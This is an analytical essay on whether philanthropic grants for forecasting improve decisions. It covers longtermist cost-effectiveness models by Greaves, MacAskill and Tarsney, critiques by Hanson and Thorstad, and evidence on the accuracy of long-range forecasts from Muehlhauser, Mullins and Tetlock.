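Some of the harshest criticism comes from people who sell forecasting. *Why Forecasting Fails Decision Makers* is by the head of the Swift Centre, a former British Treasury official who led the department's economic and financial response to the war in Ukraine. He thinks forecasters spend weeks on the exact wording of a question, while the officials they hope to help often don't know which risks to ask about.

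Even a relevant number may never reach a minister, because staff check documents first and he expects them to send back a bare percentage as too technical. Some of the ministers he worked with could not read a graph properly. Dozens of policy officials had talked to him about the research reports that funders pay for, and most laughed and said they had no time to read them.

He still thinks probabilities are useful inside an organisation, mainly because they expose disagreements that vague words hide. Two colleagues whose figures are 40 points apart can find out why, and the advice may improve even if neither figure is accurate. A staff member at Founders Pledge, another grantmaker, reached a similar conclusion after investigating a grant to a security think tank. Almost everyone he interviewed valued making forecasts more than the forecasts themselves. He doubted that any important institution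 would act differently on a forecast of 65% than on one of 63%.

The former official believes funders should have paid for training and practical help instead of more research. He recalls that the body responsible for training 50,000 British policy officials wanted forecasting workshops, as did the Bank of England, but he could not raise enough money to keep going through the six months their purchasing process would take. This may well have been a missed opportunity, but his organisation sells this kind of work, so his view of where the money should go should be discounted as much as Rosenberg's.

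The founder of Cultivate Labs, which has run forecasting projects funded by some of the same donors, said a team needs former senior officials just to get a meeting with the people who control a government agency's budget. Even if the meeting goes well, the contract can take months, or prove impossible because the agency has no suitable way to buy the service. An $8 million grant, about what the Maryland laboratory received, buys less influence in Washington than an outsider might think.

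He has worked with more than 150 companies, agencies and think tanks since 2006. He says that clients cancelled because too few employees took part or because managers ignored the results, especially results that would have required someone to admit a mistake or give up some control, and that none cancelled because the forecasts weren't accurate enough. He therefore agrees with Abramovitch that forecasts have rarely changed decisions, but he blames the organisations. The difference matters to a funder choosing its next grant, but it doesn't make the earlier grants more successful, because a funder that knowingly pays for forecasts managers will ignore has still bought something nobody uses.

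### Tracing the share of a budget

Instead of exchanging examples, the economist Eva Vivalt proposed that people who know of confidential projects pool them and estimate their combined effect. For each organisation, they would ask what share of its budget is allocated through decisions that use forecasts, and how much the forecasts change those decisions. Vivalt works on the Social Science Prediction Platform, where researchers predict the results of studies. Grantable, which reproduces American tax filings, lists her as a director of Rosenberg's institute in 2024.

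She was confident that organisations with some interest in forecasts together spend more than $100 billion a year, though she expected most to do nothing substantial with the forecasts. If forecasts inform 1% of that spending, or $1 billion, making it 0.1% more effective would be worth $1 million a year, far less than the Forecasting Fund gave away in 2025. Making it 2% more effective would be worth $20 million a year, which is more than the fund gave away.

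Abramovitch distrusted the idea because people are bad at estimating small percentages of big numbers. Vivalt answered that an organisation can look up the share of a budget and doesn't have to guess it, as it would a probability. She is right about the share, but the second percentage, which determines the answer in this example, remains a guess until someone compares decisions made with and without forecasts. Vivalt knew of no randomised trial that had done so, but she was planning one.

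Vivalt also gave a small but clear example of a forecast changing a decision. The number of participants an experiment needs depends on how large an effect the researchers expect. If other researchers predict an effect half as large as the team had assumed, the team needs about four times as many participants to detect it reliably. Vivalt now uses such predictions in every experiment she runs. In her research, averaging several people's predictions cut the squared error by about 60%, and further adjustments cut the remainder by about 60%, leaving around 16% of the original squared error.

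Abramovitch suggested that anyone who wants a forecast can just ask three smart people. Vivalt replied that asking three smart people is forecasting, and that we know from forecasting research that a handful of predictions is often enough. This reply defends the research already done, but it also suggests that a funder can now get much of the benefit cheaply.

### How much of this applies to long-range work

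Abramovitch's complaints about games and gambling hardly apply to the distant future, because few people play on questions that will stay open until 2046. He noted that betting markets on such questions tie up money for too long. If savings earn 4% a year, a share certain to pay $1 in twenty years is worth about 46 cents today. Someone who thinks an event has an even chance of happening by then would pay only 23 cents for a share that pays $1 if it happens, and the same for one that pays $1 if it doesn't. Unless the market pays interest, nobody has much reason to bet on either side.

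Rosenberg presents this as a reason to fund his institute, which pays experts directly for medium- and long-range forecasts and for conditional forecasts about policies. He is right that such work depends more on philanthropy than short-range betting does. A funder who accepts Abramovitch's case against subsidising Manifold could still fund this kind of forecasting.

Long-range forecasts face almost the same problems inside organisations as short-range ones. A minister who cannot use a percentage for next year will find one for 2070 no easier to use, and a manager who ignores a forecast from someone with an excellent record risks even less by ignoring one that nobody can check. In its last request for proposals, Coefficient Giving said that a 0.1°C rise in the global temperature predicted for ten years ahead has no clear policy implications for most individual actors. It preferred conditional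 forecasts and more detailed ones, such as hurricane rates in a particular region, but these are also harder to get right at long lead times.

Clients may want precision that honest forecasters can't offer. A former market analyst who commented on *Why Forecasting Fails Decision Makers* recalled subjects where reasonable estimates for fifteen years ahead differed by a factor of ten thousand. If he declined to give a single number, clients lost interest. He thought that spending more than about $100,000 on a forecast of a technology or market improved it little and made buyers more eager to believe it.

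Nuño Sempere, who writes a newsletter about forecasting, sees more promise in thinking about the distant future than in betting markets, which he thinks struggle to connect with real decisions. *AI 2040, forecasting founders, capital allocation, the end of OpenPhilanthropy's forecasting programme* (Sempere, 2026) argues that 2040 or 2100 can be easier to think about than the exact year in which AI matches people. One can assume that existing technologies will spread, and treat the result as the least strange future to prepare for. This could help someone choosing a career or planning a pension system. But it costs very little, so it supports thinking about 2040 more than it supports a large research grant.

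Research on meat grown from cells comes closest to an example of useful long-range research in the discussion. One participant thought that work by Open Philanthropy and others on the difficulty of producing it had plausibly improved the use of millions of dollars, because donors had good alternatives such as campaigns to free hens from cages. If so, a forecast helped fund the kind of success that Abramovitch contrasts with forecasting. But nobody showed what the donors would have done without the research, and another commenter was not sure that it had moved them in the right direction.

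## The view that the distant future is itself the reason to forecast

Both sides in the dispute over forecasting grants look for decisions that forecasts have improved, preferably within a few years. Longtermists think near-term benefit can be the wrong test. If a forecast helps a government prevent a disaster that would have ended civilisation, most of the people who benefit may live centuries from now, and a funder who counts only the next thirty years leaves them out. Familiar calls for long-term thinking cover decades or perhaps a century, according to the publisher's description of *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), but longtermists want to look much further ahead.

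In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) go further than most longtermists by arguing that in the most important decisions people face, such as how a society spends its money, the effects that matter most are those more than about a century away. They compare projects for the distant future with malaria nets, which they credit with saving a life for around $4,000.

Even on this view, a forecast has to change a decision that someone will make soon. Longtermists differ from other funders only in which of the decision's results they count.

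### What the forecast has to show

A description of a distant date isn't enough for this purpose. Someone who learned that most people in 2500 will live in floating cities would still not know what to do for them. The philosopher Christian Tarsney (2023), in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, gives four conditions for an action to make a large, lasting difference:

1. The state it aims for is much better than the alternative.
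2. The action makes that state noticeably more likely.
3. Once the world is in that state, it tends to stay there.
4. Without the action, the world would have stayed in the worse state for a long time.

The last condition is easy to overlook. If a country would have passed a good law five years later anyway, passing it now adds only five years of the law's benefits.

A forecaster can therefore be useful without describing any particular century. Greaves and MacAskill look for states that the world is unlikely to leave, and human extinction is the clearest example. The forum post *Possible misconceptions about strong longtermism* adds that the world could enter some of these states soon, so people can consider far-future effects without predicting the far future. They need to know, for example, how likely a nuclear war is and whether anyone would survive it.

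Greaves and MacAskill multiply the reduction in extinction risk by the number of future people they expect. Their main estimate is 10²⁴ people, but they also test much lower ones. For each $100 spent, they get these numbers of lives:

| Project | If 10¹⁴ future people | If 10¹⁸ future people |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 0.00003 | 0.3 |
| Preparing for pandemics | 0.02 | 200 |
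| Making advanced AI safer | 100 | 1 million |

The same $100 spent on malaria nets saves 0.025 lives. With 10¹⁴ future people, only the AI work does better, and Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that they have no hard quantitative evidence for it. They assume that an AI catastrophe has a 0.1% chance of happening this century and that $1 billion would prevent at least 1% of such catastrophes.

### A benefit that lasts until something erases it

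Tarsney asks how long the difference an action makes will last. He assumes that unforeseeable events, occurring at an average rate of *r* a year, will eventually erase it.

Suppose a country is considering a food safety law that would do $5 million of good a year. If it passes the law, there is a 0.4% chance each year that a later government will repeal it. If it rejects the law, there is a 0.6% chance each year that a later government will pass it anyway. Either event would erase the difference today's decision makes, so *r* is about 1%.

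If the benefit is a constant *v* a year, its expected total is

$$\int_0^\infty v\,e^{-rt}\,dt=\frac{v}{r}$$

where *e*⁻ʳᵗ is the chance that nothing has erased the difference after *t* years. With *r* at 1%, the law is worth a hundred years of benefits, or $500 million. The hundred years is an average. There is an even chance that the difference will disappear within about 69 years, and a 37% chance that it will last more than a century.

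A small change in *r* can matter more than anything else a funder knows about the project:

| *r* per year | Total value, in years of benefit | Share that arrives in the first 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 95% |
| 1% | 100 | 26% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 3% |
| 0.01% | 10,000 | 0.3% |

A funder who looks only thirty years ahead misses almost nothing in the top row and nearly everything in the bottom row.

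This calculation treats a benefit in 2300 as equal to the same benefit in 2030. A funder who also discounted the future by 3% a year would divide *v* by 4% instead of 1%, and the law would be worth only 25 years of benefits.

### Tarsney's richer models

Tarsney compares two grants of $1 million. One pays for public health in poor countries and provides 10,000 years of healthy life. The other pays for work that reduces the risk of human extinction, such as pandemic research. For the second grant, he counts only the benefits that arrive more than a thousand years from now. A later catastrophe would erase those benefits. So would the rise of another civilisation in place of ours, because the universe would then have had a civilisation even if humans had gone extinct.

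He deliberately makes the second grant look weak. He assumes that if everyone worked on nothing but survival for a thousand years, they would raise humanity's chance of lasting that long by only one percentage point. A million dollars buys about two trillionths of that work, so it would raise the chance by 2 in 100 trillion.

In Tarsney's simpler model, people never settle other stars and keep producing about as much welfare as they do today, which he puts at 6 billion years of healthy life annually. This is almost the *v*/*r* case, except that he stops counting after 500 million years. The research grant then adds an average of 0.00012 healthy years for each year its effect lasts, so the effect must last about 83 million years to match the health grant. That requires *r* to be below about 1 in 83 million a year. Tarsney calls this extremely demanding, since another intelligent species might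 evolve on Earth more often than that.

The result depends heavily on his pessimism about the grant. If $1 million raised the chance of survival by 1 in 10 billion, and future people produced a hundred times as much welfare as we do, the grant would be the better option for any *r* below about 0.6% a year.

In the other model, people begin to settle other stars in about a thousand years, travelling at a tenth of the speed of light. The number of stars they reach grows roughly with the cube of time, so the later years are worth far more than the early ones. Keeping his original pessimistic assumption about the grant, the value of the research compared with the health grant is:

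| *r* per year | People stay near the Sun | People settle other stars |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.0000012 | 0.0000012 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.00012 | 3.3 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.0012 | 33,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.012 | 47 million |

If people settle the stars, the research is the better option when *r* is below about 1 in 7,400 a year. Tarsney thinks the true rate is plausibly, but not obviously, that low.

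He then argues that not knowing *r* helps the longtermist. If *r* is equally likely to be 1% or 0.01%, the benefit can be expected to last 5,050 years, the average of 100 and 10,000. Averaging the two rates first would give only 198 years. Uncertainty raises the expected duration because a very low rate adds many more years than a high rate takes away.

In his own calculation, Tarsney assumes at least a 1 in 1,000 chance of space settlement and, if it happens, a 1 in 1,000 chance that *r* is no higher than one in a million a year. These two probabilities are enough to make the research worth at least 47 times as much as the health grant. He regards them as cautious but admits that such judgments are partly subjective. A reviewer suggested that the chance of some of his more extravagant possibilities, such as computers that use a star's whole output to run happy minds, might be as low as 1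 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰.

Tarsney concludes that the case for longtermism survives if people are willing to maximise expected value, even when most of that value comes from tiny probabilities of enormous benefits. Many people think maximising expected value is a mistake in such cases, and he shares some of their unease. He also concludes that the case is much harder to make without space settlement, and that longtermists should perhaps think in thousands or millions of years rather than billions. He expects preventing extinction to do better than reforming institutions or values, since later generations can more easily undo those reforms or achieve them without our help.

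### What this means for research

Greaves and MacAskill extend their argument to research. They think that even if no known project for the far future does more good than malaria nets, society might do more good by studying which projects would work, provided that later governments or philanthropists act on the findings. This is a big condition, because Abramovitch thinks forecasting has failed to meet it.

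Tarsney offers another reason to value knowledge. He imagines someone with ordinary powers who knows the exact probability of every outcome of every action they could take. This person could write instructions for the world's most important people and institutions, and include enough new theorems and accurate predictions to persuade them to follow the instructions. Tarsney infers that if we can't improve the far future, the main obstacle is our ignorance.

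But the size of the future doesn't help a funder choose between forecasting and other ways of preventing extinction, even if it favours preventing extinction over buying malaria nets. Suppose that $1 million of forecasting makes a later $100 million of spending on pandemics 5% more effective. If returns are constant, the forecasting does as much good as another $5 million of that spending, whether the future holds 10¹⁴ people or 10²⁴. If it makes the spending only 0.5% more effective, the funder should have put the $1 million into pandemic work directly.

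### Hanson on intervening events

Robin Hanson, who has spent years describing a distant future, doubts that people can do much to influence the distant future. In *Future Influence Is Hard*, he imagines someone a thousand years ago who knew that an industrial revolution was likely within a few millennia. This person might have slightly improved the prospects of their family or nation, but would have found it very hard to change the course of civilisation. Most of what they could do would have affected only the next few years or decades.

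Hanson was responding to an interview in which the physicist Max Tegmark said that people alive now could make a spectacular difference for billions of years. If so, Hanson argued, either individuals have always had that much influence or the present is unusual, and anyone who believes the present is unusual should give concrete reasons. He thinks people overestimate their influence because talking about the future is a way to affirm their values.

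He adds that any influence we have on the long term will almost certainly come from affecting the events in between. Someone who can't think of a way to affect the age of em, if it comes, is even less likely to affect the ages after it. A change with only an even chance of surviving each era is unlikely to survive many.

Longtermists can accept that influence on the distant future depends on intervening events and reply that extinction is one of them. Preventing a nuclear war next year affects the next era, which shapes every later one. They can also say that the present is unusual because, as Tarsney points out, hardly anyone a century ago could have imagined the risks that now worry people most. But he argues that the same fact also counts against them, because if new technology keeps creating dangers, the future may be no safer than the present, and *r* may stay high.

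Hanson's argument is therefore much stronger against plans to shape the values of the year 3000 than against plans to prevent extinction. It also fits the distinction between predicting the future and knowing how to change it. His medieval visionary knew roughly what was coming but not what any particular action would do about it, whereas Tarsney's imaginary author knew the effects of every action. A funder who wants to help the distant future should want to know what actions would do, but scenarios usually describe what is coming.

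### Thorstad on fading effects and thin evidence

In *The scope of longtermism*, David Thorstad gives three reasons to think that far-future effects outweigh near-term ones in fewer decisions than longtermists suppose. He doesn't claim that longtermism is always wrong.

The first is that most effects fade. Economists who looked for lasting damage from American bombing in Japan and Vietnam found that the worst-hit areas did not differ significantly from the others in population, poverty or consumption half a century later. Hiroshima and Nagasaki had regained their pre-war populations by the mid-1950s. Some effects may have lasted much longer, such as a loss of social trust in the parts of Africa that the slave trade hit hardest. But Thorstad considers these cases rare and often controversial, and most of them also had enormous effects at the time.

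His second reason is that possible good and bad effects partly cancel out when the evidence is thin. A careless driver might kill the future founder of a world government or her chief opponent, and nobody can say which is more likely. Even now, historians would struggle to say whether Rome's destruction of Carthage was good or bad for us. Forecasters also have little experience to draw on, since neither Thorstad nor Tarsney knows of general data on forecasts made more than a century ahead.

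Thorstad gives a formula, adapted from the economists Gabaix and Laibson, for how far to trust a noisy forecast of an action's value. If a person's starting estimate is zero, they should multiply the forecast by

$$D=\frac{1}{1+\sigma_\varepsilon^2/\sigma_U^2}$$

Here *σ*²_ε is the variance of the forecast's errors, and *σ*²_U is the variance of the values the person thought possible beforehand. Suppose an analyst forecasts that a policy will eventually save 1,000 lives. If *σ*²_ε is nine times *σ*²_U, *D* is 0.1 and the person should expect the policy to save 100 lives. If *σ*²_ε is 99 times *σ*²_U, the person should expect it to save 10. Better forecasting would raise *D* only if it reduced the errors at the relevant time horizon.

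Thorstad's third reason is that people may not know which options would do the most for the far future. Greaves and MacAskill's proposal to fund research is an obvious reply. Thorstad answers that the value of this research depends on how likely it is to find such options and how good they are. He thinks it will help more where a few hours of reading the existing literature would be enough to find them.

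He allows that the case for longtermism may hold for the Space Guard Survey, in which American astronomers tracked large asteroids near the Earth, because extinction is permanent, astronomers have good evidence about impacts, and Congress knew of a feasible way to find the asteroids. The survey was also a long-range forecasting project, since its astronomers predict where asteroids will be over the next century. A warning would give people time to deflect an asteroid or store food.

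Thorstad puts the survey's cost at about $7 for each future life saved, even with a low estimate of 10¹³ future people. But his inputs are a cost of $70 million, one major impact every 6,000 centuries, and a one-in-a-million chance that an undetected impact would cause extinction. These give about $42,000 per life, so the $7 figure seems to leave out the odds of an impact. With 10¹⁴ future people, the cost would be about $4,200 per life, close to the cost of saving a life with malaria nets. That figure assumes that a warning always prevents extinction. Even the best example therefore relies on a very large future population.

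In the forum thread *Is there actually a standard or convincing response to David*, one longtermist replied that a single good example is enough. If giving to an asteroid charity does more good than giving to the best near-term charity, then far-future effects decide every choice about where to give a dollar, even if the effects of many other projects fade. This is a fair reply for a donor who can choose any charity, but a forecasting group that wants the dollar for a different project still has to show that its project is at least as good.

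Thorstad thinks AI and engineered pandemics are harder cases than asteroids because the evidence is weaker and attempts to help can do harm. He notes that effective altruists put at least $30 million into OpenAI, hoping to make the industry safer, and may have helped to fund a company that will build dangerous systems. Tarsney replies to this sort of worry that good and bad effects would have to balance almost exactly to bring the expected value of survival close to zero. That is a good answer about survival itself but a weaker one about a particular grant, because its funders may not know whether it raises or lowers the risk.

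### Why the funder should say which justification applies

Suppose a $3 million study would raise the chance of the food safety law passing by one percentage point. If *r* is 1%, that increase is worth $5 million in total, but only $1.3 million of it comes in the first thirty years, so the study passes the longtermist test but fails a thirty-year one. If *r* is 2%, the total falls to $2.5 million and the study fails both. Nobody can tell in advance which rate is right, so a funder who approves the study is betting that the law will matter for long enough to justify the cost.

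The longtermist case also relies on moral views that many people reject. Some think it is neither good nor bad to create additional happy people, so they would not count most of the lives that extinction prevents. Others doubt that benefits to a vast number of people can add up to outweigh a serious harm to someone alive now. Greaves and MacAskill believe their conclusion holds under many moral theories, but Karri Heikkinen argues that it conflicts deeply with views that limit this kind of adding up. A town can commission a flood forecast to protect its present residents without settling any of these questions.

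If a funder doesn't say which justification it is using, supporters of a weak project can switch between the two. When someone doubts that the forecasts are used, they can point to billions of future lives, and when someone doubts that claim, they can say the work also helps officials today. A funder can reasonably count both benefits, but it should estimate them separately. For the near-term benefit, it should name the decision that the forecast will improve. For the distant one, it should also say what lasting state the decision would make more likely, what could erase the difference, and whose welfare it is counting.

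Some forecasting projects can be justified without the longtermist argument. A pandemic severe enough to threaten humanity would also kill a great many people alive now, and so would many less severe pandemics. If a pandemic forecast would save enough of those people to justify its cost, the funder can pay for it without taking a view on the distant future.

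## How fast accuracy falls with time

To decide whether to pay for a forecast, the town with the sea wall needs to know how often similar forecasts have been right. Hurricane forecasters have a record of this because they check their errors after every storm. There is little such evidence for forecasts that look decades ahead, and the people who have studied it disagree about what it shows.

### Why old forecasts teach so little

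Open Philanthropy wanted to know how far it could rely on forecasts made ten or more years ahead, so in 2019 Luke Muehlhauser reviewed the evidence. The ideal study would test several methods on many questions, but it would take at least ten years to produce results. He looked at old forecasts instead, and his main finding was that it is hard to learn much from them.

Many long-range forecasts are too vague to grade. One from 1964 was that reliable weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988. Nobody can judge whether it came true without first deciding how accurate a reliable forecast has to be. By contrast, a 1972 forecast that the air would contain 380 parts per million of carbon dioxide by 2000 was specific enough to check. It was slightly too high, since the measured figure was about 370.

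Even a precise forecast may be impossible to check if nobody kept the right data. In *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, Mullins (2018) came across predictions about Yugoslavia and the Soviet Union, which no longer existed, and about gross national product, a term that had gone out of use.

Most forecasters also left out how confident they were. Having half of one's forecasts come true is a good result for someone who gave each an even chance, but a terrible one for someone who was 90% sure. Few studies had a baseline, a simple method that anyone could have applied to the same questions. Kenneth Arrow's colleagues, for example, used the historical average as the baseline when they tested monthly forecasts. Without a baseline, readers can't tell a skilled forecaster from one who picked easy questions.

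Forecasters often had little reason to try hard. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, nobody connected with the most prominent long-range studies later checked their forecasts. He acknowledged that Open Philanthropy's staff wrote their own forecasts quickly while preparing grants, and worded most of them too loosely to score.

### A hundred innovations by the year 2000

A list from 1967 shows how much these gaps matter. In *The Year 2000*, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, listed 100 technical innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, asked eight experts to grade the list on a five-point scale. The panel gave high marks to the business use of computers and satellite broadcasts to homes, and low marks to human hibernation and mining with nuclear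 explosives.

Overall, the panel judged about 45% of the forecasts accurate. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, tried to work out whether that is a good score. Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates. They also listed "less likely" innovations, at odds equivalent to probabilities of about 17% to 83%, so they presumably thought everything on the main list was more likely than that. If so, they were badly overconfident. But nobody asked other experts in 1967 how likely the same innovations were, so we can't tell whether Kahn and Wiener knew more than their contemporaries.

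Accuracy also varied widely by subject. About 80% of the forecasts on computers and communication came true, while every other field scored below about 50%. The list could therefore have helped someone planning a telephone network but not someone planning a hospital, though in 1967 neither planner had a way of knowing which part to trust.

### Counting hits and misses

*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) compared technology forecasts on nine attributes, including method and lead time (how far ahead the predicted event was). It grew out of an analysis of 300 forecasts for the US Department of Defense. Only method and lead time had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Forecasts were more accurate at shorter lead times, and quantitative methods were more accurate than qualitative ones. Experts were best at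 predicting whether something would happen, while quantitative methods were best at predicting when. Forecasts about computers and robots were again more accurate than the rest, but the data did not explain why.

Open Philanthropy then paid for a follow-up on longer lead times and wider subjects. Mullins took 769 forecasts from 16 documents, including reports by the United Nations, NASA and RAND that date from the 1960s to 2000. Her team could establish what had happened for only 435 of them. It counted a forecast as a success if the event occurred within 30% of the lead time on either side of the predicted date. A ten-year forecast for 2000 was therefore right if the event came between 1997 and 2003. The results were:

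| Lead time | Forecasts checked | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 47 | 16 | 34% |
| 11–20 years | 128 | 42 | 33% |
| More than 20 years | 260 | 94 | 36% |

The success rate stays flat for forecasts that look ten or more years ahead, but the rule for success gets more generous as the lead time grows. A thirty-year forecast could miss by nine years and still count, three times the margin for a ten-year one. We would expect a flat success rate if errors, measured in years, grew in proportion to the lead time. Most of the decline in accuracy may also come in the first ten years, which would fit the earlier result on technology.

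The rule gives odd results for forecasts of quantities. If a city grows by 0.5% a year and a ten-year forecast of its population is 2% too high, the city reaches the predicted figure about four years late, so an accurate forecast counts as a failure. If the speed of a machine grows by 20% a year, a forecast that is 50% too high comes true a little over two years late and counts as a success. Muehlhauser noticed that treating every forecast as a prediction of a date led to results like these, and he advised against drawing major conclusions from the study.

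He was not convinced by its baseline either. Mullins reported that forecasts at every lead time, and forecasts made by each method, beat an uninformed guess. But a planner who can't get a good forecast extends the trend or assumes that things will stay as they are, rather than guessing at random, and the study did not show that the forecasts beat either approach.

Some differences in the data are still suggestive. Forecasts that extended numerical trends succeeded 48% of the time, compared with 16% for those that relied on expert opinion, although nearly all the expert forecasts came from a single 1964 RAND study. Forecasts about population succeeded most often, at 41%, and those about the economy least often, at 19% (17 of 91).

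Other graders have given forecasts much higher scores. In the 1990s, several writers predicted which military technologies would appear by 2020. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon*, found that these predictions had an average accuracy of 0.76 when assessed by experts. An expert rating a statement's accuracy can give credit for a near miss, whereas a rule based on dates gives none, so the higher score doesn't mean these forecasts were twice as good as those in Mullins's 16 documents.

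In *What Can History Teach Us?*, Paul Craig, Ashok Gadgil and Jonathan Koomey (2002) reviewed forecasts of American energy use in 2000 that were made two or more decades ahead. Most were too high, even though good statistics and power stations that last for decades should make energy use easier to forecast. Forecasters between 1950 and 1980 did not foresee that the economy would respond to the oil embargoes of the 1970s by using energy more efficiently, and they gave uncertainty ranges that were too narrow. Their models described the existing economy well enough but missed how people would change their habits when oil became expensive, and better records of past consumption would not have corrected that.

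### Nuclear weapons and borders after twenty-five years

Philip Tetlock's studies avoid many of these problems, because he wrote precise questions, collected probabilities and planned from the start to score them. In his early work, experts' accuracy fell towards chance at about five years. He wrote in 2015 that there was no evidence that anyone could predict politics or the economy ten years out "beyond the excruciatingly obvious". Muehlhauser looked at the scores and found that accuracy fell less than these claims had led him to assume.

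He found another hint that accuracy declines slowly in Tetlock's later forecasting tournament, the Good Judgment Project. Superforecasters picked the likelier outcome about as well a year before a question closed as four months before. Ordinary forecasters did roughly as well as chance a year ahead. Both results cover too short a time to show much about accuracy over decades, but Tetlock had also asked a few questions with much longer lead times and waited for the answers.

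*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) scores forecasts that 13 people made in 1988 and 34 people made in 1997. Both groups estimated the chance that each of 21 countries or groups would declare itself a nuclear power and back the claim with a test explosion within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about whether a country's borders would change, either because a region broke away or because of war or negotiation with a neighbour.

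Four participants in 1988 and eleven in 1997 counted as specialists on nuclear weapons because they had worked on the subject professionally. Nine of the 1997 participants were specialists on borders. The others were educated generalists. Everyone spent about a minute per country and chose probabilities in steps of 10%, so 65% of all answers were zero.

The main measure was the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who said 90% for an event that occurred would score 0.01, and one who always said 50% would score 0.25.

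| | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Nuclear weapons, generalists | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Nuclear weapons, always "no change" | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Borders, specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders, generalists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders, always "no change" | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.23 |

Errors grew with time in both subjects, about two and a half times as fast for borders as for nuclear weapons. The forecasters also had a harder baseline to beat, which gave every country the same probability, equal to the share of countries that later changed. Nobody could have known that share in 1988 or 1997. At 25 years, the specialists' error on nuclear weapons was about half the baseline's. On borders, both groups' errors were only about an eighth lower than the baseline's.

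*Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a later commentary by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, used the area under the curve (AUC) to measure how well the forecasters could distinguish between countries. The AUC is the chance that a forecaster rated a randomly chosen case that occurred above a randomly chosen case that didn't, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1.

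On nuclear weapons, the specialists' AUC barely fell, from 0.98 at 5 years to 0.97 at 25, while the generalists' fell from 0.93 to 0.89. On borders, both groups' AUC fell from about 0.86 to about 0.75, and the specialists had no advantage.

One participant in 1997 explained a set of forecasts by saying that many states could build nuclear weapons but that powerful forces held most of them back. The participant said India and Pakistan were about to declare themselves nuclear powers and North Korea was five to ten years away from doing so. India and Pakistan tested weapons the next year, and North Korea followed in 2006. According to Tetlock and colleagues, most specialists seem to have known this at the time, but people outside the field did not.

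When the specialists gave a country more than a 50% chance of getting the bomb, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the generalists. People who study a danger for a living have some reason to exaggerate it, but the specialists did not get their results by warning about every country.

### Three countries

These are the best published results for forecasts at such lead times, but they are based on very few events, since only India, Pakistan and North Korea declared themselves nuclear powers. In the commentary's example, a government that acts whenever a specialist's five-year forecast reaches 30% would have caught 82% of the cases, with false alarms in 4% of the others. But only one declaration in the data, Pakistan's in 1998, came within five years of the forecasts. The 82% therefore appears to mean that nine of eleven specialists gave that one declaration at least a 30%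 chance.

Pakistan's tests followed India's within weeks, so the two countries' tests were not independent either. Twenty-five years have produced roughly two separate episodes. If India's government had decided against testing in 1998, the specialists could have scored much worse with the same knowledge.

Tetlock and colleagues examined this kind of luck by rescoring the forecasts as if history had gone differently. If Iran had built a bomb, which the specialists had thought quite likely, their advantage would have grown slightly. In 1997 the specialists gave nuclear war a 5% chance within ten years, and the generalists gave it 13%. The specialists scored better on that question because there was no war, and they would have scored worse if there had been one. One run of history isn't enough to tell whether 5% was the better estimate.

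The average forecasts suggest that the generalists knew more than their individual scores imply. They gave India, Pakistan and North Korea chances of 51–54% over 25 years, Iraq 49% and Iran 46%, so as a group they narrowly got the order right. Averaging helped most at 25 years, probably because more of the disagreement at that distance was random error.

### Why rare, slow changes are easier

Tetlock and colleagues chose these subjects to give forecasters a chance of being right. They wanted changes that happen in between 5% and 25% of cases over 25 years, and avoided questions that nobody could be expected to answer that far ahead, such as who will be the American president.

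When change is rare, the present is a good guide to the future. If a country has a 0.5% chance each year of changing its nuclear status, it has an 88% chance of going 25 years without a change and a 61% chance of going a century without one. If the yearly chance is 5%, those figures fall to 28% and less than 1%. Anyone can forecast the slow case accurately by writing "no change". The specialists' advantage came from the few countries that did change.

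To do that, they had to know how the change comes about. A state that wants a nuclear weapon needs particular materials and skills, a motive strong enough to outweigh sanctions, and years of work that others can often observe. In his response to the study, the political scientist Daniel Treisman called this causal regularity. He thought specialists would help most where the causes are regular, but not so regular that everyone can see them. Borders change in too many ways to show such regularity. Few people understand separatism in both Sri Lanka and Spain, and someone who does may know little about the border between India and China. Treisman also pointed out that some things are easier to predict over the long run than the short run, such as the effect of economic growth on whether a country becomes democratic.

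Even with slow changes, forecasters have to add up risk correctly over time. If the chance in each period is *f* and the periods are independent, the chance of at least one event in *T* periods is

$$P = 1-(1-f)^T$$

A forecaster who gives an event a 10% chance in five years should, if the risk stays constant, give it 19% in ten years and 41% in 25. The participants' estimates were closer to this rule than to simple addition, but when they started at 10% or more, they usually raised their estimates too little. Nuclear weapons specialists came closest to the rule. A forecaster can therefore be right about the next five years and wrong about the next fifty just by making an arithmetic error.

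### Futurists and how to grade them

Most people who write about the distant future do not choose variables that change slowly or state probabilities. In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, asked the small research firm Arb to grade old predictions by the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. A little under half of the clear predictions by Asimov and Clarke had come true, and Heinlein did worse. Karnofsky's essay *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* concluded that this was respectable for people writing casually about events decades away, and that the record gave no reason to dismiss long-range prediction.

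The programmer Dan Luu disagreed later that year in *Futurist prediction methods and accuracy*. He graded a different group, mostly professional futurists, and found that most of them were right about a tenth of the time or less. He thought the grades behind Karnofsky's verdict were too generous, especially those for the inventor Ray Kurzweil. The people who did well in Luu's review tended to know their subject in detail and learn from their mistakes, while those who did badly often applied one big idea, such as exponential progress, to everything.

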